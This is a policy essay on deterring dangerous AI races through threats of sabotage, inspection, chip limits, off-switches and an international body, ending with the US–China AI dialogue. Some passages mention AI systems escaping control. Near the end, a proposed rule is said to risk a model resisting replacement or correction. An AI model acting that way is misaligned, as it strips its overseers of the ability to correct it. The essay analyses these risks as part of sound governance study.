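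The most capable competitor always wins in this model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory almost certain. In a race that isn't very decisive, two states that know each other's capabilities run a lower risk than two that know only their own, because a state gains little by cutting corners to beat a close rival. In a highly decisive race, the earlier result still holds. A state that knows nobody's capability, including its own, is never more dangerous than one that knows only its own.

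Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War history. In the late 1950s American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to build their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush, but in the case of Sputnik it caused one. The 1957 launch showed Washington that its rival was slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race, in part because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their categories, so the cases are more useful for explaining the model than for testing it.

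They also suggest that a lead matters more as a race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 American and British officials were confident that a bomb was possible, and the work became fast and secret. AI may follow the same course. As long as nobody knows which methods will lead to superintelligence, a small lead is worth little. If a developer were about to start an intelligence recursion, a lead of a few weeks might decide the race.

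This would make monitoring useful early in a race but dangerous near the end. Tan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If inspectors can show that a rival is years from deployment, a state in the suicide region can stop and work on safety. If they report that the rival has almost finished, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan would combine inspection with a promise to share the gains, but in the example with I = 1, π = 0.9 and D = 100, the loser would need 48 per cent of the prize to slow the race to the pace the two states would jointly want.

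The argument against watching a rival is incomplete because the models leave out the possibility of attack. Better information can also prevent the false alarms that Arnold describes.

Sabotage also changes the gap between competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise work by Eoghan Stafford and others, who found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Missiles or malware that set a bitter rival back by a year would create such a gap. The victim would still have most of its engineers and would now have a reason to skip tests. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the danger also rises if the loser's experiments, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster, since each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

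### Whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium

For MAIM to be stable, two states that hold back and leave each other alone must each have no reason to change course. Root (2026) doubts that they would in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which begins with a single encounter between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated encounters and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated encounters is surprising because repetition often allows players in such a dilemma to cooperate.

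In the equilibrium that Hendrycks and colleagues want, states rarely have to carry out their threats of sabotage, while in Root's both states do so all the time. The tabletop players whom David Abecassis observed behaved more like Root's states. But Root also finds that if the game includes the growing risk of misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI, the two states may come to prefer an agreement to limit that risk.

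The broader "jackpot jinx" objection is that the gains from superintelligence may have no upper limit. If so, a state choosing between moderate development, a dash for superintelligence and an attack on its rival would never choose moderation, because any chance of an unlimited gain outweighs any limited loss.

The arithmetic is correct within its limits. By the deterrence formula given earlier, if the gain from finishing is 100 times as large as the extra loss from an attack, sabotage has to succeed 99 per cent of the time to deter. If the gain is unlimited, no success rate below 100 per cent is enough.

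But a state that cared only about winning an unlimited prize would choose the path most likely to win it, and a careful path that takes five years could be more likely to succeed than a reckless one that takes two. The objection shows that a threat can't make such a state give up, but not that the state would hurry. That depends on whether waiting makes success more or less likely. A very large but limited prize leads to much the same conclusion, and it more plausibly describes what leaders believe.

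### The monthly chance of attack

A developer under threat has a reason to hurry because every extra month gives attackers another chance. The numbers below are invented and do not come from the papers above.

Suppose that attackers have a 5 per cent chance each month of disabling a project for good. The project has 12 months of building left, so its chance of finishing is 0.95 to the 12th power, or 54 per cent. If the managers add six months of safety work, the chance falls to 40 per cent. A developer that wants a finished, aligned system gains from the extra six months only if they raise the chance of alignment by more than a third, for example from 60 per cent to more than 82 per cent. The threat therefore gives the developer a reason to hurry, even if the attackers only want to prevent a misaligned AI.

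The effect on the world depends on how strong the threat is. Suppose each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining chance of misalignment, which is a version of the learning curve in Tan's model. The developer picks the amount of safety work that gives it the best chance of finishing with an aligned system:

| Monthly chance that attackers disable the project | Months of safety work | Chance that it finishes | Chance of misalignment if it finishes | Chance of a finished, misaligned system |
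|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 70% | 9% | 6% |
| 5% | 11 | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| 10% | 7 | 14% | 48% | 6% |
| 20% | 4 | 3% | 66% | 2% |

The last column shows the overall risk, calculated with the formula from the start. Raising the monthly threat from 1 to 5 per cent increases this risk, because the developer drops half its safety work and still finishes nearly a third of the time. Only a much stronger threat makes up for this, by stopping almost every project. A medium-strength threat is the worst of these, and probably also the easiest for a government to produce covertly.

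Several assumptions push these numbers up. Without any threat, this developer would keep testing almost indefinitely. A real developer would stop sooner because of its competitors, so the threat would reduce its safety work by less than the table suggests. A developer that saw a disaster as worse than an ordinary failure would also test for longer. Most importantly, real sabotage usually delays a project and doesn't end it. If each successful attack caused a six-month delay, six extra months of safety work at a 5 per cent monthly risk would bring 0.3 attacks on average, or less than two months of further delay. That is a much weaker reason to skip tests than a one-in-four chance of losing the project. Delaney's 42 per cent chance of a successful Chinese attack, spread evenly over three years, would also come to only about 1.5 per cent a month.

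The incentive to hurry is stronger if the risk of sabotage is concentrated near the end of a project. If attackers wait until a project is almost finished and then have a 10 per cent chance each month of stopping it, six months of final testing cut its chance of finishing by 47 per cent.

The incentive reverses if only risky methods trigger an attack, as with the recursion-only threat discussed earlier. Suppose a risky method takes 12 months and carries the 5 per cent monthly chance of attack, while a careful one takes 18 months and triggers no attack. The risky project finishes 54 per cent of the time and the careful one always finishes, which gives the developer a reason to accept the extra six months.

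Attackers will sometimes mistake a careful project for a risky one. The careful method still gives a developer the better chance of finishing if such mistakes disable fewer than about 3.4 per cent of careful projects a month. Above that rate, the risk from six more months of exposure outweighs the method's benefit, and the developer is better off hurrying again. A developer using the careful method would also have to trust its rivals to keep sparing it. If a government bombed a careful project by mistake, it would find it hard to restore that trust, and other developers would plan for an attack whichever method they used.

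## Inspection, earlier limits and resilience instead of a bare threat

Rivals can spare careful projects only if they can tell which ones are careful, and a threat of sabotage doesn't help them do that. Strategists have proposed several ways to improve on the threat alone. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep it but add inspections and agreements that leave projects vulnerable to sabotage. Researchers at MIRI would have states limit chips and computing power well before anyone could automate AI research. A "multi-sovereign" scheme from 2026 would put the largest AI computers under an international body and let its members switch them off. Analysts at RAND would drop the threat and make AI industries harder to attack.

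### Agreements to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to build data centres in remote places, leave their projects unfortified, accept AI-assisted inspections, and perhaps install off-switches they control jointly. Inspectors would look for signs of a destabilising project, such as fully automated AI research. Either side could then stop the other's project by sabotage or with the switch.

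The 1972 missile-defence treaty, the model for the proposed ban on fortification, lasted 30 years until the United States withdrew, so states can agree to stay vulnerable for longer than MAIM is meant to last. But while satellites can spot a bunker under construction, they can't show whether engineers have cut a data centre off from the internet. If states could enforce the ban only against bunkers, developers might keep out hackers but remain exposed to missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear this kind of unstable standoff.

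Remote sites would reduce the number of people an attack killed. Delaney recommends them to anyone who prefers MAIM to a race, because they also lower the risk of escalation. However, they would make attacks on projects that aren't dangerous more likely. The government in the earlier false-alarm example would attack on a 10 per cent suspicion. If it expected half as much retaliation for attacking a remote site, it would attack on a 5 per cent suspicion.

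An off-switch would make a mistake even less damaging, because it destroys nothing. A rival could halt a project, look into it and let it restart, and the safety researchers would still have their hardware. A country that was behind might use the switch just to catch up, though a switch that stopped both countries' projects would leave the gap unchanged. Hackers would also try to take control of the switch. It would stop only the chips that contained it, so a developer could copy its system to other chips and continue.

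### Whether the threat or the inspection comes first

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to win inspections by threatening sabotage. David Abecassis of MIRI calls this circular, since the threat itself depends on inspection. A state might avoid the problem by threatening to respond if its rival refuses to admit inspectors, because it can see a refusal without an inspection. It would then have to judge what a refusal meant. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival has broken the limit, and that a guilty rival always refuses. If an innocent rival would also refuse half the time, for fear of theft, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 18 per cent. If an innocent rival would refuse just 5 per cent of the time, a refusal raises it to 69 per cent. A government that attacks when the chance of guilt exceeds 20 per cent would therefore act on a refusal only in the second case.

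Refusing inspection is weak evidence of guilt unless inspection would be nearly harmless to an innocent developer. AI inspectors might help if they could read a developer's records and report only whether the project had crossed the line. Barnett and Scher think engineers could probably protect privacy in a similar way when detecting other dangerous technologies, by using AI monitors and wiping their memories. But each government would suspect the other of tampering with the inspector, and Delaney's worry about planted flaws also applies to inspecting systems.

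Inducements would also make innocent states less likely to refuse. Abecassis wants researchers to study deterrence that combines threats with believable promises to share AI's benefits. He warns that inspections obtained through coercion would need the utmost scrutiny, presumably because a coerced government would try to show inspectors only what was harmless.

Spying could provide the first look at a rival's project instead, but it would favour one side. If Jason Ross Arnold is right that China can see into American laboratories more easily than the United States can see into Chinese ones, China could make a credible demand for inspection first. The United States would then have to admit inspectors before it could demand the same with equal force.

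### Keeping out thieves without shutting out rivals

Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue level 5, the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker defences would let rivals see more of a project and hack it more effectively, so they would have less reason to use missiles, but would also let them steal the system.

Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead, and its rival steals the leader's newest system and gets it running in two months. The leader has lost ten months that it could have spent on safety, and two teams now have the system, one of which knows much less about it. If each team's project has a 20 per cent chance of going wrong, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 36 per cent. If the second team hurries and its chance of going wrong rises to 40 per cent, the combined chance is 52 per cent. Copies of one system would share many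 faults, so the increase would be smaller than these figures suggest.

Developers may be able to make theft harder without hiding everything. Stealing a whole system requires moving a huge file, while a spy can learn a lot from a few messages or test scores. A developer could restrict its fast outgoing connections, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and leave its other defences weaker. Rivals could then watch the project and interfere with it, but copying the system would be slow. This would not prevent the theft of ideas, because a description of a better training method may fit on a few pages, and a rival could use it to speed up its own work.

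A developer could instead adopt the strictest security and admit inspectors whom both governments accept. Its rival could then see the project but not hack it, and would need another way to stop it, such as the off-switch. If the developer tightened its security first, the rival would lose its view of the project and its means of stopping it before getting anything in return, and might attack while it still could.

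Delaney recommends research on verification whichever side of the debate a government favours, because it would make any later agreement easier to enforce. He expects that without verification, each side in a standoff would feel pressure to break out first. Inspection methods take time to develop, and a government that began work on them only after a crisis started would probably have to rely on spies.

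### Limits that outsiders can check

Barnett and Scher think the stability of a sabotage standoff depends mainly on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout takes. A breakout is a secret advance from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. The standoff can work only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to attack < breakout time

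In a hypothetical example, a dangerous system takes 12 million chip-months to train, and a rival needs nine months to detect the project, decide and attack. A state with 2 million chips could finish training in six months, before the rival could attack. If an agreement limited the state to 500,000 chips, training would take 24 months, and the rival would have time to act.

Barnett and Scher point to older treaties that did something similar. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made navies scrap existing ships. But inspectors could count ships, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles.

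Chips are the closest substitute, which is one reason Abecassis would put the red line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Governments would monitor factories and big data centres and threaten to sabotage any that exceeded the limit. The simulation described earlier supports setting the limit early, since attacks on chip factories caused the longest delays when they came early. Abecassis accepts that his version would postpone some benefits of advanced AI. It would also make the threat harder to believe, because factories that supply advanced chips matter to much of the economy, and a government might treat an attack on them as an attack on the country.

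Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit ineffective. If they cut the computing needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year, then after one year the state with 500,000 chips could break out in eight months, less than the nine its rival needs. To keep the breakout time at 24 months, the limit would have to fall to about 167,000 chips after one year and 56,000 after two. Governments would have to keep destroying or locking away chips their companies had already paid for.

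Breakout may also be quick, even with few chips, if AI systems that can automate AI research already exist. Barnett and Scher said in May 2025 that states might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and that verifying the deletion appears difficult. By August 2026 Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, so governments may already have less opportunity to set an early limit than Abecassis hoped.

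They also worry that the target may learn from each attack how to defend itself, until the saboteurs have no methods left. Governments may also be too slow to prepare those methods. And even if the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither sought dominance, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and build a misaligned system.

Barnett and Scher therefore treat the standoff as a possible route to an "Off Switch", an international system for monitoring AI and stopping it on demand. They rate the risks of loss of control and war as low under a halt that used this system, though they admit that it would be difficult to set up. In the meantime they suggest tracking every AI chip and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They also ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. The off-switches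 of Hendrycks and colleagues are one possible answer, since they would let rivals disable each other's data centres without explosives.

### An international body that its members can overrule

The multi-sovereign scheme would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few sites under an international organisation. Only those sites could do AI research above a set computing limit, which would fall as algorithms improved. The organisation would track chips from the factory onwards and monitor all exchanges between its AI systems and the outside world. It would begin with a strong executive modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled their coal and steel industries in the 1950s.

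Several parties could stop a project. The organisation could cut off a country that misused its systems, first from the most advanced models and eventually from the computers. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down computing sites remotely, and members could vote for a pause that the organisation opposed. As a last resort, a single state could fire missiles at a site, which would be far from any city. These powers of the members guard against the organisation itself falling into the wrong hands.

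The size of the minority is important. Suppose there are 20 members, each with a 50 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one:

| Votes needed to halt a project | Chance of halting a dangerous project | Chance of halting a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| 1, so that any state can act alone | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 6, or 30 per cent of members | 98% | 1% |
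| 11, a simple majority | 41% | Almost 0% |

These figures assume that the members judge independently. Real governments share intelligence and vote with their allies, so the rule would work less well than the table suggests. If each member was wrong 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, six votes would wrongly halt about a fifth of safe projects. Even so, the example shows a weakness of bare MAIM, in which the most easily alarmed state decides for everyone. The weakness is smaller in practice because only a few states could attack effectively, and most would be slower to fire a missile than to cast a vote.

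Companies and countries within such a body would have little reason to hurry, and its safety researchers could work with the most advanced systems without fear of a competitor. But a misaligned system at one of its sites might gain access to a large share of the world's computing power. States outside the body would have more reason to hide their projects.

The countries that lead in AI also have no obvious reason to hand over their chips. The scheme relies partly on pressure from European states, which would warn that building very advanced AI without cooperation threatened them, and would set out steps of escalation that could end in missile strikes. Creating the institution that should make the threat of sabotage safer would therefore depend partly on that same threat. The scheme's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

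### Promises not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. He accepts that leaders might still panic if they believed such a moment was near. He considers other dangers more pressing, including terrorists using AI to make a pathogen and AI systems that escape control.

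His strategy has four parts: the promises, better intelligence on foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which he considers the most important. AI companies would disperse, conceal and defend their infrastructure, and society would prepare for attacks and accidents. Each government would monitor the other's progress and watch for signs of lost control, but neither would have the right to stop the other. An attacker would know that the victim could still retaliate.

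The strategy's plans for intelligence and concealment conflict, because if both countries adopted it, each would be trying to hide more of its own work while learning more about its rival's. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its promises and military posture, but a rival would also want to know what was happening inside American laboratories.

Promises would be more convincing if they were enforced. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the specification of its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. This might reassure China if it could verify that the models had these rules. But the second rule could lead a model to resist being replaced, and developers might then be unable to correct it, so the promise would increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

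Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give an adversary. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. It would not try to reduce the chance that someone builds a dangerous system, but would try to prevent a war during the race.

Resilience could still reduce misalignment if fear of attack was what made developers secretive and hurried. In the invented example from the start, a threat left a total risk of 6 per cent if it had no side effects and 12 per cent if it pushed projects into secrecy. With resilience, the chance that someone builds a dangerous system would stay at 50 per cent. Resilience would have to cut the chance of misalignment from 20 to 12 per cent to match a threat with no side effects, but it would beat a threat that pushed projects into secrecy as long as misalignment stayed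 below 24 per cent. The case for Mazarr's strategy therefore depends a lot on how harmful the threat's side effects would be.

### Effects on developers

The designs would push developers in different directions:

| | Vulnerable projects with inspection | Limits on chips | International body | Resilience without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Some, mainly by discouraging automated research | Potentially long, if the limit keeps falling | As long as members keep voting for it | Little |
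| **Secrecy** | Falls if inspectors reveal little, rises after an attack | Moves to algorithms and small sites | Falls inside the body, rises outside it | Rises, because companies conceal infrastructure |
| **Hardening** | Banned, though isolation is hard to detect | Banned in bunkers and on submarines | Strong security against outsiders, with switches for members | Encouraged |
| **Haste** | Remains when a project is close to the line | Falls if states enforce the limit early | Falls inside, may rise among holdouts | Less fear of attack, but still fear of falling behind |

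Nobody has tried these designs, so these assessments are judgements. The chip limits look best for preventing haste, because a government that catches a breach years before superintelligence has time to investigate and negotiate. They are also the most vulnerable to progress in algorithms, which could continue in offices that inspectors don't visit. A country could add inspections of research staff and their records, but these would reveal the methods that developers least want to share.

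A government can make its own projects safer without a rival's consent. Rendall and colleagues think the United States should prioritize such efforts and cooperation. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a more cautious United States might lose less than its leaders fear. The argument would weaken if China changed course, and more inspection would help the United States notice the change.

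### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun talks that might lead to some of these measures. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. President Trump and President Xi held a summit later that month, and ChinaTechNews's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a direct line for AI incidents. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

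In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He said they were still establishing the direct line. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, at Trump and Xi's third meeting that year, and that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

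By the time of that speech, the dialogue had produced an agenda and a promise of a direct line. Bessent's account included no inspections, limits on computing power or commitment to refrain from sabotage. Even the exchange on testing would cover only part of the problem, because a country can test models carefully before releasing them and still let unreleased ones automate its research. A rival would most want to know about the unreleased models.

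The direct line could be useful sooner. Barnett and Scher list emergency communication among the measures that might stop a sabotage standoff from escalating. If an American laboratory's system misbehaved and officials suspected a Chinese attack, they could ask Beijing before responding. China could falsely deny an attack, so its answer would have limited value, but the call would at least give both sides time to investigate.

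Warnings about lost control are harder to combine with a threat of sabotage. A government that reports such an incident reveals that it has a powerful system it can't control, which gives rivals a reason to attack. It might therefore try to contain the system quietly and warn its rivals only after that failed. Each government would have less reason to delay if both promised to help with promptly reported incidents and not to use a report as grounds for sabotage.
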